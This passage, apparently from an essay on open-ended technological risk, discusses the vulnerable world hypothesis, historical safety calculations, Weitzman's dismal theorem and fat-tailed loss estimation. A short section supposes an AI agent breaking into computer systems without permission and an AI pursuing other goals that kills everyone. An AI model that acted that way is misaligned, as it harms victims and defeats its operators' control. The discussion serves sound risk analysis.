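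His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Nobody knew this before studying the physics. If bombs had been easy to make, a government that wanted to prevent their use would have had to suppress much of physics or confiscate the world's glass.

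Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people wishing to destroy. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. With eight billion people alive, the first threshold is 1.2 billion deaths, so a technology could devastate civilisation in this sense without causing extinction. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

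In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to the picture of drawing blindly from an urn. He argues that technologies develop from related ones by steps that people can explain, so researchers could map the dangerous ones in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a good mechanic, who can find a fault in a car without knowing every detail of its parts. Bostrom's own history of the bomb gives some reason to doubt that even leading experts could draw a reliable map. In a 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, annoyed by a report of the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

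A map of these technologies might also help the people it was meant to stop. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) compares some dangerous ideas to demons that appear when someone says their name, because knowing that something is possible may be most of the work of making it. His example is early warnings about AI, which seem to have inspired some founders of the leading AI companies.

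The urn may also make disaster look more certain than it is. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis Nick Bostrom's new paper* worries that readers will conclude that anyone who keeps drawing must eventually draw a black ball, though Bostrom does not claim this. That conclusion would follow if each draw had the same chance of being black, but new defences can change the odds. Nielsen argues that the danger of a technology depends on what surrounds it, which would mean that a ball's colour is not fixed. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building rules.

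Nielsen adds that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "friendly world" hypothesis, the idea that such a devastating technology is extremely unlikely to arise, and thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without argument. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium dust to show how a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. Fire would be unknown there until chemists learned enough to start one, and the first fire might burn across the planet. He has checked the chemistry only roughly.

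Much of the controversy concerns Bostrom's suggestion that some black-ball technologies would require mass surveillance. A reply to the forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that his claim is narrower than readers often suppose. It applies to a biological weapon so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions, and Bostrom does not claim that such a weapon will appear.

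The urn metaphor is a poor guide to two-sided risks. Its grey balls include mixed blessings, but it has no colour for a technology that might turn out to be either wonderful or ruinous. Advanced AI is one such technology, and people don't yet know how it will turn out.

### How evidence changed three placings

During the Second World War, American physicists considered whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released might cause more nuclei to fuse until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists compared the energy the reaction would produce with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure of a value, they chose one that made a runaway reaction more likely. Even then, the air would lose more energy than the reaction produced, so the reaction would die out.

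The first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere. The best-known written version of the calculation of that risk dates from 1946, although Baum presents it as if it came before the test. Even that version calls for more work, citing "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is more confident in its summary of Baum's paper, which says the physicists understood the physics well enough to rule the danger out. Edward Teller, one of those physicists, had written in October 1945 that the risks were greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

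In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California calculated what it would take to set off a self-sustaining explosion in the oceans. The water would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains. Even then, the bomb would have to be about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded. The calculation showed that this apparently unbounded loss was practically impossible, though nuclear war remained a danger for other reasons.

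Biologists faced a similar question in the 1970s, when they learned to move genes between species. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and cause an epidemic. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments that might be more dangerous. For some experiments they recommended using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

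The US National Institutes of Health issued rules along these lines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as none of the feared epidemics occurred. Routine recombinant DNA work now looks like a bounded risk with large benefits, including cheap human insulin. But researchers could learn safely only because they could start with weakened organisms and contain their mistakes. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria doubt that any containment would be reliable enough, so researchers might discover the danger only after an accident.

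Particle colliders are the third case. They smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and some people feared that a collision could destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or a clump of "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself. Another fear was that a collision could shift the universe into a lower energy state in which life could not exist. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, many of them more energetic, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

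This reply needed correcting because cosmic-ray collisions are not quite comparable to head-on collisions in a machine, where debris may linger instead of flying away at high speed. One group allowed for this difference and put the risk of a strange-matter disaster below 2 in a billion for each year that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider ran in New York State. Another team, writing the collider's safety review, gave a limit of 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called it "a comfortable margin of error". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the team changed this to 1 in 50,000 after the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the analysis, and withdrew any claim to judge what risk would be acceptable. These figures are upper limits rather than best estimates, but a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing eight billion people is still an expected loss of 160,000 lives.

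In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a subtler gap in the argument for its safety. Even if disasters of this kind were common, anyone able to discuss them would live on a planet that had escaped, so our survival is weak evidence that the process is safe. They corrected for this by taking into account when the Earth formed. According to Discover's *Doomsday Odds Calculated*, they concluded that natural causes destroy at most one habitable planet in a billion years, and that the risk from accelerators is a thousand times smaller.

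### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the collider reports to make a general point. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster *if its argument is sound*. Anyone deciding whether to proceed needs the overall probability, which is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

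Bostrom's recommendation to allow for flawed limits rests on the same reasoning. The example in the paper also starts from a reported risk of 1 in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, but it assumes only a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if there is a flaw. Even so, the overall risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though they have strong reasons to be careful. Long arguments are more likely to contain an error because each step can introduce one. The strange-matter estimate for the New York collider had about thirty steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error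 at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error.

A flaw can lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. A spacecraft sent to Mars was lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had adequate theory, but their model left out the main source of the bomb's energy. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but the theory he relied on was flawed because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

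The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues suppose society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the overall risk of a disaster that killed everyone would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and that the existing safety report should not be treated as final.

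Their demand seems reasonable, but it does not show that the collider was dangerous. A mistake in a safety argument leaves the danger unproved, and most unproved dangers are not real. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction, for instance, lowered the upper limit on the risk. The collider's safety case also had three layers. The first was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge that would make cosmic rays a fair comparison. The third was that if both of these failed, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter, or similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each layer had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail once in a million cases. The layers share some physics, so the protection is weaker than that.

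The argument also limits how reassuring a very small probability estimate can be. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote that safety case, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Human reasoning is not reliable enough to justify acting on that figure as it stands.

Ord and colleagues respond to readers who think the reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. They say there is no plausible way for the pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also accept that their own paper may contain a mistake, but even a 90 per cent chance of one would still raise the 1 in a billion estimate to about 1 in 10 million. The correction matters only when the stakes are very high and the calculated risk is very small. The same allowance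 for error might raise a 10 per cent risk only to 10.001 per cent.

### Advanced AI

No calculation like those in the collider reports shows that the probability of disaster from advanced AI is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so nobody can dismiss the risk as a remote fantasy. These probabilities are based on judgment rather than statistics, but the paper points out that this is common in risk management. For example, the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to rely on.

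Baum explains why the gains and losses from AI might both have no limit. The argument depends on the claims that the most intelligent agents tend to gain the most power and that an AI system could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The final system might end poverty and allow a much larger population to live well if it served human interests, but it might kill everyone as a side effect if it pursued some other goal. Baum's example is a chess program that turns the planet into a computer to find better moves. Someone who rejects either claim has much less reason to count AI among the technologies with open-ended risk on both sides, though AI could still do great harm in other ways.

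A single scientific discovery by AI is weak evidence of an open-ended gain, because its value depends on how soon people would have made it without AI. Evidence that AI speeds up research in general would be stronger, especially if the extra research then improved AI. Suppose the pace of research doubles after six years, and each later doubling takes two-thirds as long as the one before. However many doublings occurred before a physical or economic limit stopped them, they would all fit within 18 years. If each doubling took longer than the last, progress would still accelerate, but much less dramatically. In either case, the pace would not yet have doubled in the fifth year. The absence of a lasting doubling so far would therefore be evidence against a rapid change already under way, but much weaker evidence against a later one.

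If an AI agent breaks into a computer system without permission, and its operators notice, stop it and repair the damage, the loss from that incident is bounded. The incident is still evidence about how large the losses from AI could become, because it tests whether people can keep control. It is more worrying if the operators learn of the intrusion from the victim, or if many copies of the agent behave the same way, since one weakness could then cause failures in many places at once.

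People also differ about what AI can do because they reason from different fields. Nielsen notes that economists tend to treat it as an economic problem and security experts as a security problem, and that the two groups have different intuitions about which dangers are possible and which defences would work. He thinks much of the dismissal of extreme risks comes from people who lack the relevant intuitions, though he also observes that many of the firmest believers in those risks take their intuitions from science fiction.

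Abstaining may be harder with AI than with the other technologies in the table. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, but Baum notes that advanced AI could run on any sufficiently powerful computer, and that ordinary, useful software may contribute to its development. Giving up everything that might lead to it could mean giving up much of modern computing. Abstaining also leaves other dangers in place, so the risk of using a technology has to be compared with the risk of going without it. Baum gives a hypothetical case, asking whether people should launch an AI system with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if humanity would otherwise have a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else.

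## Estimating an expected loss when no ceiling is known

An analyst who cannot find a ceiling can assume one and check how much the expected loss depends on it. Suppose the smallest possible loss is 1, and the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is 1/*x*ᵃ. The number *a* is the *tail exponent*, and the smaller it is, the fatter the tail. The fat-tailed losses in the insurer's table had an exponent of 3. If losses are capped at *C*, so that any larger loss counts as *C*, the expected loss is 2 − 1/*C* for an exponent of 2, 1 + ln *C* for an exponent of 1, and 2√*C* − 1 for an exponent of 0.5.

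| Tail exponent | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 15 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 2,000 | 179,000 |

With an exponent of 2, the analyst can ignore the cap. With an exponent of 1, each tenfold increase in the cap adds 2.3 to the expected loss. With an exponent of 0.5, raising the cap a hundredfold makes the expected loss about ten times as large. In the last two cases, the expected loss would be infinite without a cap, so any finite estimate depends on a cap that nobody knows.

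Past losses may not reveal the problem. If the exponent is 0.5, half of all records of 100 losses contain nothing larger than about 21,000, so their averages are also below that figure, but the expected loss with a cap of eight billion is 179,000. Estimating the exponent instead of the average helps only if the estimate is precise, because with the same cap, an exponent of 1.1 gives an expected loss of 10 and an exponent of 0.9 gives 89.

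### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The fat tail in this example was an assumption. Weitzman showed in his "dismal theorem" that a fat tail can also arise because people have limited data about how widely outcomes vary. His model has two dates, the present and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption is 1 today and *c* in the future, after climate damage. Growth is ln *c*, which is negative if people end up poorer.

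Weitzman asked how much consumption people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. An extra unit is worth more to someone who has little. Economists call this worth *marginal utility*, and Weitzman took it to be 1/*c*^η, where *c* is consumption and η measures risk aversion. The car owner's logarithmic utility corresponds to an η of 1, and Weitzman considered 2 a plausible value. If η is 2, someone with a tenth of today's consumption values an extra unit 100 times as much as someone today does.

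The argument then has four steps.

1. Suppose growth follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and a known standard deviation *s*. If risk aversion is 2 and people do not discount the future, they would give up e^(2*s*²) units today. That is 1.6 units if *s* is 0.5, 7.4 if *s* is 1, and about 66 million if *s* is 3.
2. In practice nobody knows *s*, and people must infer it from a finite number of observations. More observations make a large *s* less likely but never rule it out. A 1 in 1,000 chance that *s* is 3 would alone add about 66,000 units to the average.
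3. Averaging over every possible *s* turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. The two look much alike in the middle, but the Student-t has a fat tail. The probability density of a very large fall of size *y* in ln *c* shrinks like 1/*y*^(*n*+*k*), where *n* is the number of observations and *k* represents the strength of prior knowledge.
4. Marginal utility after such a fall grows like e^(η*y*). An exponential eventually outgrows any fixed power, so the average is infinite however large *n* is.

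The infinity comes from futures in which people consume almost nothing. If *n* + *k* is 30 and risk aversion is 2, marginal utility starts to grow faster than the probability shrinks only when *y* reaches 15. Consumption is then about one three-millionth of today's level, so a person who now lives on $10,000 a year would have about 0.3 cents. Nobody could survive on that, so Weitzman added a floor below which consumption counts as death.

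### What a floor on consumption changes

Weitzman tied the floor to the value people put on survival. His parameter λ measures how much extra consumption someone would require in return for a small chance of death. If λ is 100, which roughly matches estimates of the value people put on their own lives, a person would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for 1 per cent more consumption. With risk aversion of 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption, or about 0.01 when λ is 100. Weitzman thought that λ should presumably be much higher for the survival of civilisation, and a λ of 1,000 lowers the floor to about 0.001.

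The floor makes every answer finite, but the answer still depends on where the floor is. Weitzman calculated that if λ is 1,000, society should be willing to give up about 83 per cent of its consumption to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The same calculation gives 33 per cent if λ is 100 and 98 per cent if it is 10,000, and nobody has good evidence for choosing among these values.

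If people agreed on a floor, the estimate would approach the true value as data accumulated. But for any given amount of data, a low enough floor lets the extreme tail dominate the estimate again. Weitzman noted that the economic models of climate change at the time did not cover losses of consumption anywhere near 99 per cent.

Some limits affect the estimate more than others. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) surveys later work on this. In one model, a floor at 0.5 per cent of current consumption makes it worth paying 10 per cent of consumption a year to prevent all warming. Lowering the floor to a ten-millionth raises the figure to 99 per cent. Another model limits temperature instead, and the figure stays between 3 and 5 per cent whether the maximum warming is 20°C or 50°C. The temperature limit seems to matter little in this model largely because the assumed damage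 is mild. The model assumes that 11°C of warming would reduce output by only 20 per cent, whereas Weitzman thought warming of 10 to 20°C would "effectively destroy planet Earth as we know it".

### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of the economics of climate change, thought the theorem was a useful warning but rested on very strong assumptions. In a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid with a minute chance of hitting the Earth, which people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay however small the chance, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies do not behave like this, and Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

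This objection works against the infinite result but not against the version with a floor. If λ is 1,000 and the chance of impact is 1 in 10 billion, it is worth giving up about a ten-millionth of a year's consumption to deflect the asteroid. With world output at about $100 trillion, that is roughly $10 million, far less than the $10 trillion cost. Weitzman had also explained that he worried less about asteroids than about warming because astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions, which keeps the estimated probability low. He treated a large impact as a once-in-100-million-years event and put the chance of more than 20°C of warming within two centuries at about 1 per cent. He said such warming was roughly 10,000 times as likely as a large impact, though his figures give 5,000.

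Nordhaus also argued that a fat tail does not by itself produce an infinite result. In his simpler model, consumption has a fat-tailed distribution, whereas in Weitzman's the logarithm of consumption does. Nordhaus's result is infinite only if risk aversion is high enough relative to the tail exponent. To estimate the exponent, he looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of the periods, and by more than half in 1.1 per cent. He estimated an exponent of 4.2 for the whole sample of disasters.

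He concluded that even with an exponent of 3, an infinite result would require risk aversion of at least 4, which is more than people normally show. The threshold should be 3, because his formula uses the exponent of the probability density of low consumption, which is one less than the exponent he measured. The difference matters because he estimated an exponent of only 2.4, give or take 0.75, for falls of more than 70 per cent. That range includes 2, the value Weitzman considered plausible for risk aversion, so the evidence does not rule out an infinite result. Countries in the sample could also rely on trade with, and aid from, a world economy that had not collapsed.

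Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman had averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. He showed that averaging can exaggerate the uncertainty when studies are independent. In his example, one sample has 10 observations and another has 10,000. Averaging their margins of error gives a margin about 18 times too wide, because the larger sample provides almost all the information.

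Nordhaus instead proposed a physical limit, using 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels from Antarctic ice. Carbon dioxide causes warming, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so a simple comparison of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels overstates how much warming the gas causes. The result can therefore serve as an upper limit, which he put at about 12°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. This limit on temperature doesn't cap the damage that warming could cause.

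He added that the theorem does not imply any particular policy. Suppose the largest asteroids would destroy everything no matter what anyone did. The expected loss might be infinite, but those asteroids would not affect how much to spend, because spending could not change the outcome.

### Weitzman's reply

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered an earlier version of Nordhaus's critique, published the same year. He agreed that nobody would give up everything to avoid a catastrophe. He used infinity to show formally that the treatment of the tail can outweigh everything else in a calculation. An analyst who removes the infinity gets a large finite number, whose size depends on the method of removal.

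Weitzman defended his use of the 22 studies by arguing that most climate scientists would see them as different models, not as repeated samples from one model. Half of the studies gave at least a 5 per cent chance of warming above 6.4°C. Even if Nordhaus's method reduced that chance to 2 per cent, Weitzman would still find it disturbing. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same type of utility function in his own climate model. If that function produces absurd results for extreme losses, Nordhaus's recommendations also depend on a questionable choice.

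The most practical disagreement was over whether people could watch the climate and change course if warming turned out to be severe. Nordhaus thought they could. Weitzman replied that carbon dioxide stays in the air too long to rely on this. By his rough figures, about 35 per cent of what people add remains after 100 years and 20 per cent after 1,000. Later work partly supports Nordhaus. Conte and Kelly report models in which a few decades of temperature readings make the tail much thinner, which leaves time to adjust. In one of these models, the best policy still cuts emissions more at first than it would if the climate's sensitivity were known.

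### Which objections hold

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, the economist Antony Millner (2013) assessed the whole dispute. He found that most objections, though not those to the utility function, apply only to Weitzman's original model, and that modest changes to the model restore Weitzman's result.

Millner answers the objection that Weitzman calculated the value of only the first extra unit of future consumption. A starving person may value the first mouthful of food without limit and still want only a finite meal. Likewise, if people could send consumption safely into the future, a finite amount would be enough. But cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely, perhaps without ruling it out, so it does not deliver a guaranteed amount of consumption to the future.

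Millner works out when such a policy is enough. Let the probability density of a very high temperature rise *T* shrink like 1/*T*^*g*, and let consumption shrink like 1/*T*^γ. Expected utility is finite only if

*g* > 1 + γ(η − 1).

Nordhaus's model uses a γ of 2, and one theoretical distribution of climate sensitivity has a *g* of 2. With these values, expected utility is finite only if risk aversion is below 1.5. With a γ of 6.7, which Weitzman estimated in later work, risk aversion must be below 1.15. If risk aversion is 2, a policy must thin the tail to keep expected utility finite, raising *g* above 3 when γ is 2 and above 7.7 when γ is 6.7. Nobody knows how much a given cut in emissions would raise *g*.

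Physics offers a better reason to doubt the fat tail. The more sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, the longer it takes to finish warming. In a simple model, warming by any given date therefore has a limit even if eventual warming does not. Millner accepts this but says it limits only temperature. The standard damage formulas keep consumption above zero at any temperature, even one at which human blood would boil. If consumption instead falls to zero at some temperature, any chance of reaching it makes the result infinite again when risk aversion is 1 or more.

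The choice of prior also matters. Weitzman started from a fat-tailed prior for *s* because he took it to express complete ignorance. Millner notes that another accepted way of expressing ignorance leads to a thin tail. An analyst who knows almost nothing about *s* can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on how they express that ignorance.

Millner's own remedy is a utility function that stays finite when consumption is zero. A larger value of its parameter ν makes ruin less bad. In his example, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 reduces the value of a guaranteed extra unit by a factor of about 100 million. The result hardly changes when ν is above 1, so he suggests that values in that range might make a good alternative.

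That stability depends on treating ruin as a fairly mild loss. Millner's example uses risk aversion of 4. If ν is 1 and zero consumption means death, λ is about 1.6, whereas evidence about how people value their own lives suggests about 100. Matching that evidence would require a ν of about 0.05, where the answer is still very sensitive to the choice of ν. Conte and Kelly report that empirical estimates of ν range from far above 1 to below zero.

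Even if every person assigns a finite badness to ruin, the average across society may have no limit. Suppose half the population gives a certain catastrophe a badness of 2, a quarter gives it 4, an eighth gives it 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average, which grows without limit as the number of groups increases. A real population has a most cautious member, which keeps the average finite, but Millner argues that a few very cautious people can still have a large effect on it. Surveys and public spending may not reflect their views. He therefore doubts that low spending on asteroid defence shows how much society should pay to avoid catastrophe.

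Millner also objects that Weitzman and his critics implicitly judge a future by the average utility of the people alive in it. A catastrophe that drives consumption towards zero would kill many or all of those people, so anyone calculating the expected loss must take a view about population size. He favours adding up how far each person's utility exceeds a fixed level, which reduces the weight of catastrophes. The disagreement about whose lives count therefore affects the expected loss as well as the ceiling.

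### Harms that cannot exceed the world's population

Deaths from war look fat-tailed, but the world's population puts a ceiling on them. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, devised a way to use that ceiling. They collected data on 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and scaled the deaths to the world population of 2015. On this scale, an eighth-century war that killed 1 per cent of humanity counts as 72 million deaths.

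A standard analysis of these figures suggests an infinite average, which is impossible. Ignoring the largest wars would avoid this but would also discard the most important evidence. Cirillo and Taleb instead convert each death toll *Y* into a number *Z* that has no upper limit:

*Z* = *L* − *H* ln[(*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)].

Here *L* is the smallest death toll they consider and *H* is the world population, 7.2 billion. If *L* is negligible, a death toll of 10 million stays almost exactly the same, 3.6 billion becomes 5 billion, and 7.1 billion becomes 31 billion. As *Y* approaches the whole population, *Z* approaches infinity.

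They then estimate the tail of *Z* with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that models values above a high threshold without modelling the whole distribution. Finally, they convert the result back into deaths and calculate the average, which they call the "shadow mean". It is finite and at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record. It is higher because it accounts for possible wars larger than any in the record.

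The conversion barely changes the historical data. Relative to population, the deadliest conflict in the collection was China's Three Kingdoms wars, which killed up to 19 per cent of humanity. That is about 1.4 billion people at the 2015 population, which the formula converts to 1.5 billion. The ceiling therefore matters mainly for wars deadlier than any in the collection.

Old death tolls are unreliable. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million. When Cirillo and Taleb repeatedly drew a random number between the low and high estimates for each war and recalculated the tail exponent, it hardly changed. They report that their conclusions would also hold if a third of the data were missing. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the general reason for relying on the exponent, which is that random variation affects it less than it affects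 the average.

These checks do not test every assumption. Scaling by population assumes that a modern war could kill as large a share of humanity as an ancient one. Historians also group separate campaigns under one name, such as the Mongol invasions, which makes some conflicts look larger than any single war.

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied the same method to 2,500 years of pandemics. They again found a tail so fat that the average would be infinite without a ceiling, and described the actual risk as large but finite.

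The method requires a known *H*, so it works for deaths among people now alive but not for a loss that includes future generations.

### Signs that an estimate has failed

The most direct test is to move the cutoff. Nordhaus gives the example of a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners might start by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent annual chance, and find that houses should stand 100 metres from the fault. They then repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, they can ignore rarer earthquakes. If it keeps rising, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the analysis has not found a best distance.

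Another warning sign is that new records exceed old ones by wide margins. Conte and Kelly contrast the 100-metre sprint, in which new records are close to old ones, with hurricane damage. Katrina caused 10 per cent more damage than the second most costly American hurricane since 1980, which caused 44 per cent more than the third. A normal distribution fitted to hurricane damage gave only a 1 per cent chance that a storm would cost more than $31.1 billion. That implies fewer than one such storm in 71, but three of the 71 storms exceeded that amount.

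Analysts can also calculate the average amount by which losses above a threshold exceed it, then repeat the calculation at higher thresholds. In the insurer's thin-tailed example, this average excess is about $1.4 million at every threshold. If the tail exponent is 2, the average excess equals the threshold, so losses above 10 average 20 and losses above 1,000 average 2,000. An average excess that keeps rising with the threshold suggests a fat tail. However, few losses lie above a high threshold, so the estimate there rests on little data, and the test becomes unreliable if the true average is infinite.

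If the largest loss makes up much of the total, the sample average may be close to meaningless. In theory, the largest loss's share of the total shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, provided the true average is finite. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, criticises the use of this check on pandemics. He shows that the share can shrink very slowly for a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, when its parameters match the epidemic data. A large share therefore shows that the sample average is unreliable, but not that the true average is infinite.

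An estimate is also unreliable if two formulas fit the known range equally well but disagree beyond it. Doubling a large amount of warming divides consumption by 4 if γ is 2 and by about 100 if γ is 6.7. Small amounts of warming provide little evidence about which value of γ is right.

An answer that never changes can also be suspicious, because the analyst may have left out the tail rather than found it unimportant. Weitzman noted that standard analyses recommended letting greenhouse gases approach the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide had stayed between about 180 and 280 for the previous 800,000 years, until industry raised it. He found it implausible that uncertainty about such an unprecedented change made so little difference to the advice.

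A failed estimate may still be good enough for a decision. Conte and Kelly cite an estimate from Nordhaus's model that eliminating carbon emissions would cost about 7.4 per cent of world output. If it is worth paying more than that under every plausible floor on consumption, governments can decide to eliminate emissions without knowing whether it is worth paying 10 per cent or 99 per cent. If it is worth paying less under some plausible floors, the decision also depends on the choice of floor, and governments need another rule, such as precaution, to settle it.

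## Weighing an open-ended gain against an open-ended loss

An analyst who cannot calculate an open-ended loss still knows that it counts against a technology. If the gain is also open-ended, the analyst may not know whether it outweighs the loss.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to bring a gain or a loss, and the size of either has a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 0.5. As before, the expected size is 2√*C* − 1 if nothing can exceed a cap of *C*. One analyst believes that gains could reach a million but losses only 10,000:

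- Gain: 0.5 × 1,999 = 999.5
- Loss: 0.5 × 199 = 99.5

The expected value is +900. A second analyst, who believes that losses could reach a million but gains only 10,000, calculates −900. The two analysts agree about all but the largest 1 per cent of outcomes, so they could look at the same long record of experience and still disagree about whether the technology is worth having.

With a cap of *G* on gains and *L* on losses, the expected value is √*G* − √*L*. Raising both caps can move this value in either direction, depending on how much each is raised. It rises without limit if *G* is always four times *L*, and falls without limit if *L* is always four times *G*. Without any caps, the expected gain and the expected loss are both infinite, so their difference is undefined.

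### Two tails that do not cancel

The standard example in mathematics is the *Cauchy distribution*. Suppose you stand a metre from an endless straight wall and point a laser at it in a random direction. The spot lands *v* metres from the point on the wall nearest you, with distances to the left counted as negative. Then *v* has a Cauchy distribution, with probability density 1/(π(1 + *v*²)). Half of all spots land within a metre of the nearest point, but a few land extremely far away.

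The distribution has no average, even though its symmetry suggests an average of zero. As Wilkinson explains in *The unexpected value of the future*, the right-hand side contributes plus infinity and the left-hand side minus infinity. Cutting off both sides at the same distance does give zero, but cutting off the right side ten times as far out as the left gives about 0.73, however far away the cutoffs are.

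Repetition does not help either. The average of a million independent Cauchy outcomes has the same distribution as a single outcome. Knight's principle of consolidation, by which an insurer's good and bad luck largely cancel out, therefore fails for such outcomes.

### The Pasadena game

A simple coin game can have the same defect. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes *n* tosses. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the original version in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*.

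Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, changed the payoffs so that wins alternate with losses. They called the result the Pasadena game.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| *n* | 1/2ⁿ | ±2ⁿ/*n* | ±1/*n* |

The last column adds up to about 0.69 in this order. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity, so the total depends on the order of addition. Taking two positive terms for every negative one gives about 1.04. Taking one positive term for every four negative ones gives zero, and one for every sixteen gives about −0.69. Choosing the right order can produce any total, even though reordering the terms doesn't change the game.

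*Putting Expectations in Order* replies that decision theory gives several conflicting verdicts on the game rather than none, and that the order in which outcomes are added should matter. That may help with coin tosses, which happen in sequence. But the possible futures of a technology have no natural order, so a study that adds two good scenarios for every bad one may reach a different total from one that alternates them.

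Another response is to use the average payoff over many plays, which is very likely to be close to 0.69. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran called this the game's "weak expectation" and proposed it as the value of a single play. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, used a modified version of the game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor guide to one play. This objection is especially relevant to a technology that people can release only once. The Cauchy distribution lacks even a weak expectation, because the average of many draws is as spread out as a single draw.

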